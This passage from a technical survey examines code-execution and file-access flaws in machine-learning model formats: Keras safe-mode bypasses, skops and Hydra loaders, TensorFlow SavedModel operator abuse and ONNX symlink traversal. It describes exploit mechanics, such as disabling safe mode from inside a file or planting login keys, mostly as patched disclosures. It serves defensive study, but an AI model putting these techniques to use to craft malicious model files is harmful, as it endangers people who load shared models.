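Research services that let many people experiment on the same large model face a related problem, because the operator has to decide whether to run users' code on its server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed a declarative alternative for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for studying the internal workings of models too large for most researchers' computers.

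The NNsight library converts an experiment written in Python into a graph of operations, then sends it to NDIF as JSON. Some connections copy values out of the model into the experiment, and others put changed values back. The rules forbid connections that would create a loop. In one example, an experiment sets three of the numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

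The paper compares this with two other systems. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe for several users to share a model this way, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. Petals spreads a model across volunteers' computers but leaves custom code on the researcher's own machine, so intermediate results have to travel back and forth. NDIF was much faster than Petals when experiments changed values inside the model. The tests measured speed and did not include attacks on the server, so they don't show how secure the graph format was.

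NNsight has since moved away from this approach. According to the description of version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, users can write "ordinary Python" that runs either locally or on NDIF. An NNsight guide for AI agents explains that the library now extracts the user's code, compiles it and runs it directly alongside the model. Researchers can therefore use normal `if` statements that depend on values inside the model, and can print those values as the experiment runs. However, a fixed list of operations no longer limits what an experiment can do, so a server that accepts such code needs another form of protection, such as a sandbox.

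## Keras, skops and Hydra files that name Python objects

A Keras model file describes its network in JSON, but that JSON can name Python classes and functions unrelated to neural networks. The loader looks up each name and calls what it finds. Files in skops, a format for scikit-learn models, work similarly, as do the settings that several libraries read with Hydra, a configuration tool. Researchers have used all three to run arbitrary code, usually by naming functions that were already on the user's machine. Developers fixed these flaws mainly by limiting what a file can name, but Keras had eleven more security advisories in 2026.

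### How a `.keras` file becomes a network

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive. Kovelamudi and Chollet list its three parts in *Save, serialize, and export models*: `config.json`, which describes the architecture; a weights file in HDF5, a general format for numerical data; and a small file of metadata such as the Keras version.

Every object in `config.json` has the same four fields. The guide's example is a regularizer, which penalises large weights during training:

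```
{"module": "keras.regularizers", "class_name": "L1",
 "config": {"l1": 0.005}, "registered_name": null}
```

The loader turns such descriptions into a network in four steps:

1. It finds the Python module `keras.regularizers` and takes the class `L1` from it.
2. It converts the values in `config` into Python objects. A value can itself be a description with the same four fields. For example, the description of a linear layer contains another one for the method that sets its initial weights.
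3. It creates the object by passing these values to the class.
4. When it has all the layers, it connects them by calling each one on its inputs.

JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) points out that the fourth step runs objects from the file while the model is still loading, which is why the step matters for security.

The `registered_name` field is for classes that the model's author wrote. The archive doesn't contain the code for these classes, so the user has to supply it separately. In this respect Keras is stricter than Transformers, whose `auto_map` field can point to a Python file in the repository. Keras's weak point was that it used a name from the file to import a module, whereas a strict module list uses the name only to find an entry in a fixed table.

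### Lambda layers and safe mode

A Keras Lambda layer wraps a Python function, so a designer can add a small calculation for which Keras has no layer. If the function is a lambda (a Python function without a name), Keras saves its compiled code in the model file. The file is then no longer purely declarative, even though the code is inside a JSON document.

Older versions of Keras ran code stored in Lambda layers without the user's approval. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), an attacker could add a malicious Lambda layer to a popular model and republish it. Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, a default setting that stops the loader with an error if it finds stored code.

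Safe mode had two gaps from the beginning. It applied only to `.keras` files, not to the two older formats Keras could also load. It also didn't check for Lambda layers that name an existing function instead of storing code.

### CVE-2025-1550: any function as a layer

Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader imported any module a file named. If the class name referred to an ordinary function, the loader treated it as a layer without further checks. In their test file, one of the "layers" was `subprocess.run`, which starts other programs. The file gave the command to run as that layer's input, so the loader executed the command when it connected the layers. Safe mode was on but didn't prevent this, because it blocks stored code and the file contained none.

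JFrog achieved the same result with a Lambda layer that named an existing function. This was harder because Keras always passes a tensor as the function's first argument, and a function that runs system commands expects text. JFrog's researchers instead named a harmless function from Python's standard library that finds the smallest items in a list. It accepts the tensor and also takes a second function, which it applies to every item. For that second function, they chose one that runs system commands.

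Version 3.9, released in March 2025, limited the loader to four packages: Keras itself and three companion libraries.

### CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906: Keras's own functions

The new allowlist contained whole packages, and Keras includes many functions that aren't layers. Eight days after the release, JFrog pointed out that a Lambda layer could still call `keras.utils.get_file`, which downloads a file from the internet. The model file can set both the web address and the destination folder, so an attacker could add a key to the list of keys accepted for remote login to the victim's computer. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-8747, lists version 3.10 as vulnerable and 3.11.0 as the first fixed release.

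Digregorio and colleagues independently discovered the download function and also found a more serious problem, which became CVE-2025-9906. While loading a model, Keras keeps the safe-mode setting in a shared store, where an internal function can change any value. In their file, a Lambda layer called this function to turn safe mode off. Another layer then called Keras's own loading function on a second model, whose stored code could now run. As in the LightGlue flaw in Transformers, the file overrode a setting that the user should control.

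Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* describes part of the fix, also in version 3.11.0. Keras now applies safe mode before it reads the configuration, and the configuration can't change that setting. Digregorio and colleagues describe two further changes. Anything a file takes from a Keras module must belong to `KerasSaveable`, a base class for the parts of a model that Keras can save, and the developers blocklisted several internal functions.

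### CVE-2025-9905: a setting that old files ignored

Keras still loads models in an older HDF5 format (`.h5` or `.hdf5` files). The function `load_model` opens both old and new files and accepts the `safe_mode` setting for either. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) explains that the function handed old files to a separate loader without passing the setting on. An attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer containing malicious code, which would run without warning even if the user had explicitly turned safe mode on.

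The Keras documentation mentioned that the setting applied only to the newer format. But when the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

PyTorch had made a similar mistake with `weights_only` and TorchScript files. The reporter suggested that Keras refuse to load old files in safe mode. The developers instead extended safe mode to the old format in version 3.11.3, so old files still load, but with the same restrictions on Lambda layers as new ones.

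### Dangerous settings in permitted layers

The base-class rule doesn't help if a genuine Keras layer is dangerous. The `TorchModuleWrapper` layer lets a Keras model include a PyTorch module, which it stores as a pickle program inside `config.json`. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) reports that Keras versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 loaded this pickle with PyTorch's restrictions off, even in safe mode. The Keras developers published a fix two weeks after HiddenLayer reported the flaw to them.

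`StringLookup`, a layer that looks up text in a vocabulary, had a less serious problem. Its vocabulary setting can be a file path. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package*, a malicious model could use this setting, even in safe mode, to read the user's files or make the user's machine contact an address chosen by the attacker.

The fixes of 2025 did not systematically check the settings of permitted layers, and several of the flaws found in 2026 involve values that Keras used without enough checking. GitLab lists eleven distinct advisories for that year, which fall into four groups:

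| Effect | Advisories | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | 3 | One layer loaded outside TensorFlow models. In two other cases, Keras treated an unset safe mode as if the user had turned it off. |
| Revealing private files | 3 | A weights file could refer to other files on the user's disk. |
| Reaching files outside the intended folder | 3 | Keras did not properly check layer names or the paths inside archives. |
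| Exhausting memory | 2 | A small weights file could declare an enormous tensor. |

The layer in the first group is `TFSMLayer`, which loads a TensorFlow model from a location given in the Keras file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) states that Keras 3.13.0 did this even in safe mode, and that the attacker's code then ran at inference. According to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, a copy of the release notes, safe mode has blocked the layer since that version.

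The other two flaws in this group affect programs that rebuild or copy parts of a model without calling `load_model`. Safe mode is then unset, so its value is `None`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), Keras treated `None` as if the user had deliberately turned safe mode off, so it loaded the code stored in Lambda layers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* (2026) describes a similar flaw in `TorchModuleWrapper`. An attacker who controls just the model file can exploit these flaws only if the victim's program uses one of these less common functions.

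It isn't clear exactly which versions these flaws affect. For the Lambda flaw, OSV lists only version 3.14.0, while Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists all 3.x versions before 3.15.0. For the `TorchModuleWrapper` flaw, OSV's description lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its version table lists it as fixed.

The remaining eight advisories don't require the file to name a Python function. An HDF5 file can refer to another file for a tensor's data. A malicious weights file could therefore make Keras read a private file from the user's disk and store its contents as weights. The attacker could then recover the contents from the model's outputs, or from a copy the user saved and shared. Safe mode doesn't cover reading weights. Keras's first fix missed virtual datasets, a second HDF5 feature that can refer to other files. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* records that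 this version banned both features and applied the checks to old `.h5` files too. Safetensors never had this problem, because its offsets can only refer to positions in the same file.

GitLab's example of a memory attack is a file of no more than 400 KB that specifies a 50 million by 50 million tensor, which would need 10 million gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keras first fixed the flaw only in its tool for editing model files. Debian's *CVE-2026-12570* notes that `load_model` was still vulnerable and lists version 3.15.0 as affected, while GitLab lists only earlier versions.

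According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3632* (2026), Keras used layer names to create folders without removing `..`, which refers to the parent folder. A model could therefore use a layer's name to create folders or write files outside Keras's temporary working folder.

### Whether safe mode is a security boundary

A security boundary is a barrier that developers commit to defending, so they treat any way around it as a vulnerability. Google, which handles many security reports about Keras, has been reluctant to treat safe mode as a security boundary. In 2024, it had taken a similar position on the original Lambda problem, which it did not consider a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already warned that untrusted models are equivalent to untrusted code. The CERT Coordination Center published a CVE entry anyway, to encourage users to update. It doubted that all the newer users of shared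 models understood the risk.

When Digregorio and colleagues reported the `.h5` flaw in 2025, Google's security team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team had changed its view since the earlier report about turning safe mode off, and now advised: "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." It also told the researchers that a truly safe mode in Python "isn't really possible" for this purpose, because "models are code". But the team said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

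Google's advice to users is sound because researchers have found many ways around safe mode, but its claim about Python is too strong. A Python loader could accept only layers on an approved list, with literal settings, and the fixes have moved Keras in that direction. It would have to reject Lambda layers and any wrapper that contains a pickle, so some existing models would stop working. Safe loading is infeasible only if Keras must keep supporting those models.

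The Keras developers were also right to fix the flaw without promising that safe mode will stop every attack. Anyone could have copied the attack from the public report, and the fix stops it for everyone who updates. But many people update slowly. In the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out, the next most downloaded versions were 2.15.0 and 2.13.1, both from 2023.

### How the setting affects users' confidence

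Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about how safe they felt when loading shared models. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. They rated their comfort with four short Python scripts from 1 to 10. Two scripts loaded a Keras model and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two loaded a PyTorch model and differed only in the `weights_only` setting.

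| Setting | Mean comfort, off | Mean comfort, on | Worried about arbitrary code execution, off | Worried about arbitrary code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and p = 0.005 for PyTorch). Users can reasonably feel safer with either setting on, since both block real attacks. But with safe mode on, only 4 of the 44 respondents from outside cybersecurity were still worried about arbitrary code execution, which is too few given safe mode's record.

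The name `safe_mode` may explain part of the difference between the two settings. But the researchers also told respondents that with `weights_only` on, they would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code. Importing shared code adds a risk, which some respondents may have recognized.

The sample was small and came from social media and direct contact with professionals, so it may not represent people who load models in general. Machine learning or AI was the main field of 33 respondents, and cybersecurity of nine. The researchers describe the results as indicative. A comfort rating also doesn't show what someone would do with a real file. The researchers did not tell respondents that the survey was about security, which makes it less likely that people exaggerated their concern.

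### Skops: checking one value and using another

Skops saves models as an archive with a JSON description. Its developers present it as a secure alternative to pickle, though they warn that it may have unresolved security issues. Before loading a file, the user can call a function that lists any types skops doesn't trust and decide whether to approve them. This protects the user only if the list matches what the loader will do. Digregorio and colleagues found two cases in which it didn't, and a third in which skops skipped the check.

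CVE-2025-54413 involved an entry that fetches a named part of an object, such as one of its methods. Skops checked the entry's module and class but not the field that specified which part to fetch. An attacker could start with a trusted scikit-learn object, fetch one of its methods, and use that method to reach Python's table of built-in functions, including those that run text as code. The user would see only a request to approve `builtins.int`, Python's type for whole numbers. `getattr` creates the same danger in pickle files, but here the user had no way of noticing it. Version 0.12.0 requires the stated module and class to match the real object and includes the requested part in the list that the user sees.

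CVE-2025-54412 was a flaw in how skops handled entries that call functions from `operator`, a standard Python module. Skops joined the entry's module and class into one name and checked that name, but the loader ignored the module and always used `operator`. In the researchers' example, the user saw `sklearn.SGDRegressor.call`, which looks like part of a scikit-learn model, but the loader ran `operator.call`, which calls any function it receives. Skops 0.12.0 accepts such an entry only if its stated module is `operator`.

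CVE-2025-54886 allowed a pickle file to run code when skops generated a model card, a page of documentation about a model. Skops loads the model to create the card, and if the file was not a ZIP archive, it silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. The check used the file's content rather than its name, so even a pickle file ending in `.skops` would run its code. Since version 0.13.0, users have to allow pickle explicitly.

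The first two flaws resemble those in Diffusers, where one function checked the files and another decided what to run. A loader can avoid this by looking up the object once, checking it, and using that same object without reading the file again. Even with a correct list, the user must still decide which scikit-learn types to approve, and may not know which are safe.

### Hydra: settings that can call any function

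Hydra is a Python library, maintained by Meta, for managing complicated program settings. Its `instantiate()` function reads a field called `_target_`, which normally contains the name of a class, and creates an object of that class. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three model libraries that passed settings from downloaded files to this function without adequate checks.

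The developers of these libraries apparently overlooked that `_target_` can name anything Python can call, including functions. In its tests, Unit 42 set `_target_` to Python's `exec`, which runs text as a program, and put a program in the arguments field. The program ran as soon as the library loaded the model.

| Library | Developer | Where the settings are stored | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, a framework for many kinds of AI model | NVIDIA | A YAML text file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
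| Uni2TS, for forecasting trends in data | Salesforce | `config.json`, next to the weights | July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok, for encoding and decoding images | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | `config.json`, or the header of the weights file | June 2025 |

Uni2TS and FlexTok store their weights only in safetensors. The safetensors loader worked correctly for both, but FlexTok converted the text metadata in the file header into settings and passed them to Hydra. A safe weights format therefore can't protect users from a program that treats the file's metadata as instructions.

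Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025, although the one in NeMo had existed since at least 2020. By January 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on the site use, almost 50 of which use Hydra. Hydra is safe when the settings come from the program's own developers, so these libraries are not necessarily all vulnerable.

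Hydra's developers responded by adding a warning to the documentation and writing a blocklist of dangerous functions, but the blocklist was not yet in a released version in January 2026. Hydra compares the text of `_target_` with names on the list, such as `builtins.exec`. This check is easy to evade because the same Python function can be reached by many names. For instance, if a module imports `os`, everything in `os` is also available through the importing module. Hydra's developers acknowledge in the documentation that the list is incomplete.

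NeMo's fix searches the settings for every `_target_`, including nested ones, and first checks that each name begins with an approved package. But NeMo's own modules import `os`, so a name that begins with `nemo` can still lead to a function that runs system commands. NeMo therefore also looks up the object and checks its class and the module it actually comes from. The other two libraries added allowlists too, and FlexTok's developers updated their documentation to advise loading models only from trusted sources.

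### Which properties these formats provide

The table describes versions in which all the flaws above are fixed. The last column shows what happens when a program passes a model's settings to Hydra without an allowlist.

| Property | Keras with safe mode on | Skops | Hydra without an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | Intended, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. | Only if the user approves no dangerous types and the checks are correct. | No. The settings can call any function. |
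| No outside effects when run | Intended, but dependent on every permitted layer and its settings. | Dependent on the types that the user approves. | No. The settings can insert code that acts later. |
| Memory safety | Dependent on Keras and on the software that reads HDF5. | Dependent on scikit-learn and the other libraries that a file can use. | No. Code from the settings can corrupt memory. |
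| Bounded cost | No. Safe mode does not limit the size of a network. | No. Approving a type does not limit the resources it uses. | No. Code from the settings can use any amount of time or memory. |
| Known origin | No. The archive does not prove who published it. | No, for the same reason. | No. The settings do not prove who wrote them. |
| Expected behaviour | No. The weights can contain a backdoor. | No. The saved model can contain a backdoor. | No. Code from the settings can alter the model. |

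## TensorFlow graphs whose operators can reach files and networks

SavedModel, TensorFlow's format for complete models, stores a network as a graph of connected operators and contains none of the author's Python code. That rules out most of the attacks that worked on Keras and Hydra files. However, some of TensorFlow's own operators read or write files or send data over the network, and a malicious graph can use them the first time someone runs the model. TensorFlow's developers don't consider this a flaw, and they advise users to treat every model as a program and run untrusted ones in a sandbox.

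### How a Python function becomes a graph

A SavedModel is a folder. According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, its main file, `saved_model.pb`, holds the graph and a set of signatures, which are named functions that take and return tensors. The `variables` subfolder holds a checkpoint with the trained weights, and the `assets` subfolder holds other files the graph uses, such as a vocabulary text file.

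One example in the guide is a Python function that prints a message and then multiplies its input by a stored number. Saving and using it takes four steps:

1. The author calls the function. TensorFlow traces the call, which means that it runs the Python code with a stand-in for the input and records every TensorFlow operation.
2. TensorFlow saves the recorded graph, which reads the stored number and multiplies the input by it.
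3. The user loads the folder. TensorFlow rebuilds the graph and restores the stored number from the checkpoint.
4. The user calls the function, and TensorFlow runs the operators.

The message appears in the first step and again in the second, because TensorFlow also traces the function while saving it. It doesn't appear when the user loads or calls the function, because Python's `print` is not a TensorFlow operation and tracing doesn't record it. If an attacker put a Python call that runs a system command in the same place, the command would run on the attacker's own machine and would be missing from the saved file.

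The user doesn't need the author's source code, or even Python, because a C++ program can load the same folder. But the saved function accepts only the kinds of input the author traced it with. Any other input causes an error, because TensorFlow doesn't have the Python code to trace again.

### Operators that do more than arithmetic

A list of vetted modules has no outside effects if every module only does arithmetic on its inputs. A SavedModel also relies on operators the user already has, but TensorFlow's operators do more than arithmetic. Some read training data from disk, fill a vocabulary table from a text file or save the weights. Others exchange data between computers that share the work. This is convenient for a company that wants to run the whole program on a server without Python.

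Anyone who writes a model file can use the same operators. Tensors in TensorFlow can hold text as well as numbers, so one operator can read a private file and pass its contents to another that sends them to a remote computer. The rest of the graph can still calculate a correct prediction, so the user may notice nothing. *PAIT TF 302*, a rule description from Protect AI, the company behind the scanner ModelScan, calls SavedModels "packaged code". It gives `ReadFile` as an example of a standard operator that an attacker could use to read any file on the user's machine.

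Zhou and Song's attack on PyTorch's restricted loader also relied on built-in file operators. In both frameworks, the attacker uses only permitted operators, and the permitted set is too broad.

TensorFlow also has operators for conditions and loops, so a graph can wait for a particular input before it does anything harmful, or repeat a calculation without a fixed limit. A SavedModel can therefore combine this kind of computation with access to files and networks, neither of which a module list allows.

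### The TensorAbuse attacks

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, examined how much an attacker could do with TensorFlow's existing functions. In version 2.15.0 they identified 1,083 persistent functions, meaning those that TensorFlow saves as part of a model. They then used large language models to analyse what each function can do and sorted the results into five main capabilities. They needed only 20 of the functions to build four attacks, which they call TensorAbuse.

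Digregorio and colleagues ran all four as part of the tests of their monitoring tool and describe what each one does:

| Attack | What the model does |
|---|---|
| File leak | Reads a sensitive file, such as a private login key, and sends it to the attacker's server |
| IP exposure | Contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's internet address |
| Code execution | Creates a Python file that Python will import in place of a widely used library |
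| Shell access | Adds the attacker's key to the keys accepted for remote login, and sends the attacker the victim's username |

The last two attacks work by writing a file that another program will later read and act on. The graph doesn't have to start a program itself, so removing every operator that can start one would not prevent arbitrary code execution. The file also stays on the machine even if the user deletes the model.

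Zhu and colleagues tested the four attacks against ModelScan and the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, Google's site for sharing models. Neither ModelScan nor the two sites' checks detected any of the attacks. The researchers reported this to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan's developers.

Scanners did a little better in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), which tested newer tools on the same attacks. ModelScan flagged the file leak and the shell access because their graphs contain operators that call other computers. ModelAudit flagged all four attacks because their graphs contain operators that save and restore checkpoints. The other two scanners, PickleScan and Fickling, don't support SavedModel.

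Ali and Case didn't count any of these warnings as detections, because both tools give the same warnings for harmless models with the same operators. This decision is clearly right for ModelAudit, since saving and restoring weights is routine. It seems too strict for ModelScan, because few people who download an image classifier need it to contact other computers, and they could reasonably reject any model that can, whatever its author intended.

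### Searching for hidden capabilities

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, similarly searched TensorFlow 2.18.0. They started from the four capabilities that malware typically needs: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network and receiving it. TensorFlow has functions that openly do these things, but a scanner can easily look for their names. Nabeel and Starov therefore looked for persistent functions that have one of the four capabilities as a side effect.

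They gave the search to an AI agent, a language model that plans a step, uses a tool and decides what to do next based on the result. One of its tools picked out persistent functions from TensorFlow's source code, and another judged whether an attacker could misuse them. The agent could also consult TensorFlow's documentation and search the web for discussions of a function. Nabeel and Starov then checked its findings by hand. Their published examples include the following:

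| Ordinary purpose of the operator | Outside effect |
|---|---|
| Building a dataset from records of a fixed length | Reads a file |
| Filling a lookup table, such as a vocabulary | Reads a file |
| Saving a list of tensors | Writes a file |
| Printing a message | Adds text to a file |
| Inspecting a value during debugging | Sends the value to another computer |

TensorFlow records the printing operator during tracing, unlike Python's `print`, so the operator is still in the graph when the user runs the model.

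A person can confirm each finding by running the operator and seeing whether a file changes, so false alarms are not a serious problem. Operators that the agent missed are much harder to detect. A blocklist based on such a search would probably be incomplete, and each new version of TensorFlow could add operators to check. Nabeel and Starov also found that language models sometimes had trouble writing working examples for rarely used functions, and they recommend that a person check the code.

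Nabeel and Starov propose using a language model for detection too. It would read the whole graph, identify operators with any of the four capabilities, and look for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file from it and sending data to another computer. This could separate malicious models from harmless ones better than a list of names, but they published no test of its accuracy.

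### Whether the demonstrations work on another machine

Nabeel and Starov hid two demonstration attacks in a tiny model that multiplies its input by a stored number. One reads a secret file and sends it to a server. The other downloads a malicious program to the user's home folder and sets the user's shell startup file to run it later.

Both use `tf.py_function`, which places a call to a Python function inside a graph. TensorFlow's *tf.py_function* warns that the function's body is not saved with the graph, and advises against using `tf.py_function` in a model that someone will restore in a different environment. According to TensorFlow's documentation for a related function in a data-preparation library, an older version of the operator "will not work and will cause an error" once someone has saved and reloaded the graph.

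The demonstrations as published should therefore fail on a victim's machine. In the first, the Python function converts the file's contents to text before the next operator sends them, so the model should stop with an error before the secret leaks. The second might contact the attacker's server but should stop before writing the program to disk. Nabeel and Starov themselves point out in their background section that SavedModel doesn't support running arbitrary Python code directly.

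This weakens the two examples but not the general argument. TensorFlow does save the file and network operators themselves. The TensorAbuse attacks also seem to work after the model is saved, since two other research groups ran them and recorded their effects on the machine.

### Harm at first use

Loading a SavedModel rebuilds the graph and restores the weights, but the operators inside a signature don't run until someone calls that signature. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed that all four TensorAbuse attacks happen during inference. A user who sees no errors or unexpected network traffic while loading such a model therefore still knows very little about what it will do when it runs.

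Loading a SavedModel can also be unsafe, because the model can include an initialisation function that the loader runs to set up resources such as vocabulary tables. Operators in that function run before the user supplies any input.

Delayed attacks are common in other formats. Ali and Case built a monitor called ModelShield, which loads each model, runs it on made-up inputs and records what it does to the machine. They used it on 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. In 19 of the 41, the harmful behaviour appeared only when the model ran, so a check that stopped after loading would have missed them.

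None of the 41 malicious models was a SavedModel. Most were some kind of pickle file, which is easier to weaponise. But only 0.8% of the models scanned, or roughly 1,200, were TensorFlow or Keras models, so the survey can't rule out malicious SavedModels. With about 41 malicious models in 145,000, one would expect none in a sample of that size even if SavedModels were as risky as the rest.

Running a model once in a monitored environment is a better test than only loading it, but a graph with a condition can run harmlessly until it receives a particular input. Ali and Case acknowledge that their monitor records only what a model does during the test.

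### TensorFlow's security policy

TensorFlow's developers state in their security policy that models are programs, and that using an untrusted model "is equivalent to running untrusted code". Users who load a SavedModel from a stranger should therefore assume that it can execute arbitrary code. According to an older version of the policy, a running graph may read and write files, use the network and start other programs, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process.

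The current policy treats checkpoints separately. A checkpoint holds the values of variables but no graph, so its risk depends on the code or graph that uses them. If a program only multiplies the values, a malicious checkpoint can change its predictions but can't give an attacker access to the user's files. But TensorFlow variables can also hold text, and if a program uses that text to build a file path, whoever wrote the checkpoint could choose which file the program reads or overwrites. TensorFlow's developers warn that this could lead to arbitrary code execution, and they don't promise that checkpoints are safe in general.

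According to Ali and Case, Zhu and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for exploitable operators and inspects their settings, such as file paths and network addresses. However, a path stored in the checkpoint doesn't appear in the graph, so a scanner would have to examine both and work out how the graph uses the stored path.

TensorFlow's developers accept a report as a vulnerability only if it affects a use that the policy describes as safe, and running an untrusted model isn't one. The TensorAbuse attacks therefore don't qualify, so users can't rely on an update to stop them. Memory-safety bugs in operators qualify only if an attacker can exploit them through a benign model of the kind used in production. The developers don't count a model exhausting a server's memory as a vulnerability.

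A narrow policy like this is clear. Keras's safe mode seemed to protect users and often didn't, whereas TensorFlow's developers say they offer no such protection. But someone who wants only a classifier gets a file with the powers of an installed program, and has to isolate it themselves.

### Blocking the operators

Ali and Case consider blocking legitimate framework functions impractical because harmless models depend on them. This is a strong objection to a scanner that rejects any model with a file operator, but a loader could be more selective. Most models need files only to restore their weights and perhaps to fill a vocabulary table, and these files are in the model's own folder. The loader could read them itself and refuse any graph with other file or network operators. This would break some existing models, mainly those that save data or communicate with other machines. ONNX, another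 graph format, starts from a much narrower set of operators.

Protect AI instead recommends the `.keras` format, but a `.keras` file could load a SavedModel through `TFSMLayer` until safe mode blocked that layer. Digregorio and colleagues noticed the problem while studying harmless models and found that all four TensorAbuse attacks worked through the layer. Files in any format that can embed a SavedModel have the same access to the machine as a SavedModel.

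### Which properties SavedModel provides

The table assumes that the user runs the model without a sandbox.

| Property | SavedModel |
|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | No. The file contains no Python code, but its initialisation function can run operators that write files. |
| No outside effects when run | No. Standard operators can read and write files and use the network. |
| Memory safety | Not guaranteed. The developers don't treat a bug as a vulnerability if only a malicious graph can exploit it. |
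| Bounded cost | No. A graph can contain loops and enormous tensors. |
| Known origin | No. The folder can include a fingerprint of its contents, but this does not identify the publisher. |
| Expected behaviour | No. Both the graph and the weights can contain a backdoor. |

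## ONNX graphs limited to standard operators

ONNX stores a network as a graph of operators, as SavedModel does, but its standard operators only calculate with tensors. None of them can open a file or contact another computer, so a model that uses only these operators can't harm the user's machine unless the software that handles it has a bug. Several such bugs became public in 2026, in the code that locates weights stored outside the main file. Even without bugs, an ONNX graph can describe a calculation that never ends, and an attacker can build a backdoor entirely from standard operators.

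### What an ONNX file contains

Facebook and Microsoft introduced ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, in 2017 so that developers could train a model in one framework and run it in another. An ONNX file uses protocol buffers, a binary format for structured data. Written out as text, without the values of the weights, the digit network from the module-list example would look roughly like this:

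```
operator set: 17
digits (float[1,784] image) => (float[1,10] scores)
weights: float[784,128] W1, float[128] b1, float[128,10] W2, float[10] b2
{
  hidden = Gemm(image, W1, b1)
  active = Relu(hidden)
  scores = Gemm(active, W2, b2)
}
```

Each of the graph's three nodes applies one operator. `Gemm` computes the linear layer, and `Relu` computes the ReLU module. Every input, output and weight has a data type and a shape, so the software can check that the nodes are compatible before it runs them. The ONNX project sometimes revises its operators, and the version number on the first line specifies which definition of `Gemm` applies.

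The weights are normally in the same file as the graph. But a protocol-buffer file can't exceed 2 GB, so larger models keep their weights in separate files. For each tensor, the main file then gives the path to the weight file, relative to the model's folder, and the position and length of the data in it.

To use the model, the user needs a runtime, a program that has its own implementation of each operator. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime is a common choice and doesn't need Python.

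### Why the standard operators are safer

A standard ONNX operator takes tensors and returns tensors. Some operators work on text, so a graph could assemble the path of a private file, but ONNX has no counterpart to TensorFlow's `ReadFile` that could open it. Operator names are also harmless, because the runtime looks them up in its own table, not in the user's Python installation.

scikit-learn's *Model persistence* compares ONNX with skops, pickle and two relatives of pickle, and calls ONNX the "most secure option". Converting a scikit-learn model to ONNX discards the original Python object and keeps only the calculation. The user can't get the object back, and some models have no ONNX equivalent. The same page warns that ONNX can represent arbitrary computations, and recommends running models in a sandbox to protect against attacks on computing time and memory.

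Some security guides nevertheless classify ONNX as a format that can run code. *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* (Thoemmes, 2024), an article for the security company Snyk, does so in a table, although its text describes ONNX as safer than pickle. The risk it describes comes from custom layers, whose implementation could include any Python code. The table is a poor guide to relative risk, because it lists SavedModel as free of this risk even though SavedModel's operators can write files.

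### Custom operators

Developers can define operators that ONNX lacks. They can combine standard operators inside the file, which gives the model no new capabilities, or they can write the operator as a program. If they write a program, the ONNX file contains only the operator's name and settings, and the user has to obtain a library with the code and register it with the runtime before the model will load.

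Registering a supplier's library means running the supplier's code, much like turning on `trust_remote_code`. This is the intended behavior, so there is no flaw to patch. An attacker who controls only the model files can include a library in the download and ask the user to register it, but can't make the runtime load it. Users who don't need custom operators can refuse any model that contains one.

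### Paths that lead outside the folder

A standard ONNX file can refer to something outside itself only through a path to external weights. ONNX is supposed to accept only files inside the model's folder, but that folder can contain a symbolic link, which redirects to a file elsewhere on the disk. Git repositories and many kinds of archive can include symbolic links, so a downloaded model can too.

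The ONNX library had a check meant to reject links. Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* explains that the check tested whether the path was a regular file, using a function that follows links first, so a link to a regular file, such as a private login key, passed. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) rates this flaw 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.21.0 as the fix. That version also fixed a closely related flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) traces to the function that locates external data.

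Either flaw could load a private file as if it were weights. An ONNX graph can't send the contents anywhere, but it can copy a weight tensor to its output. If a company offered the model as an online service, an attacker could read the file by sending the service a request.

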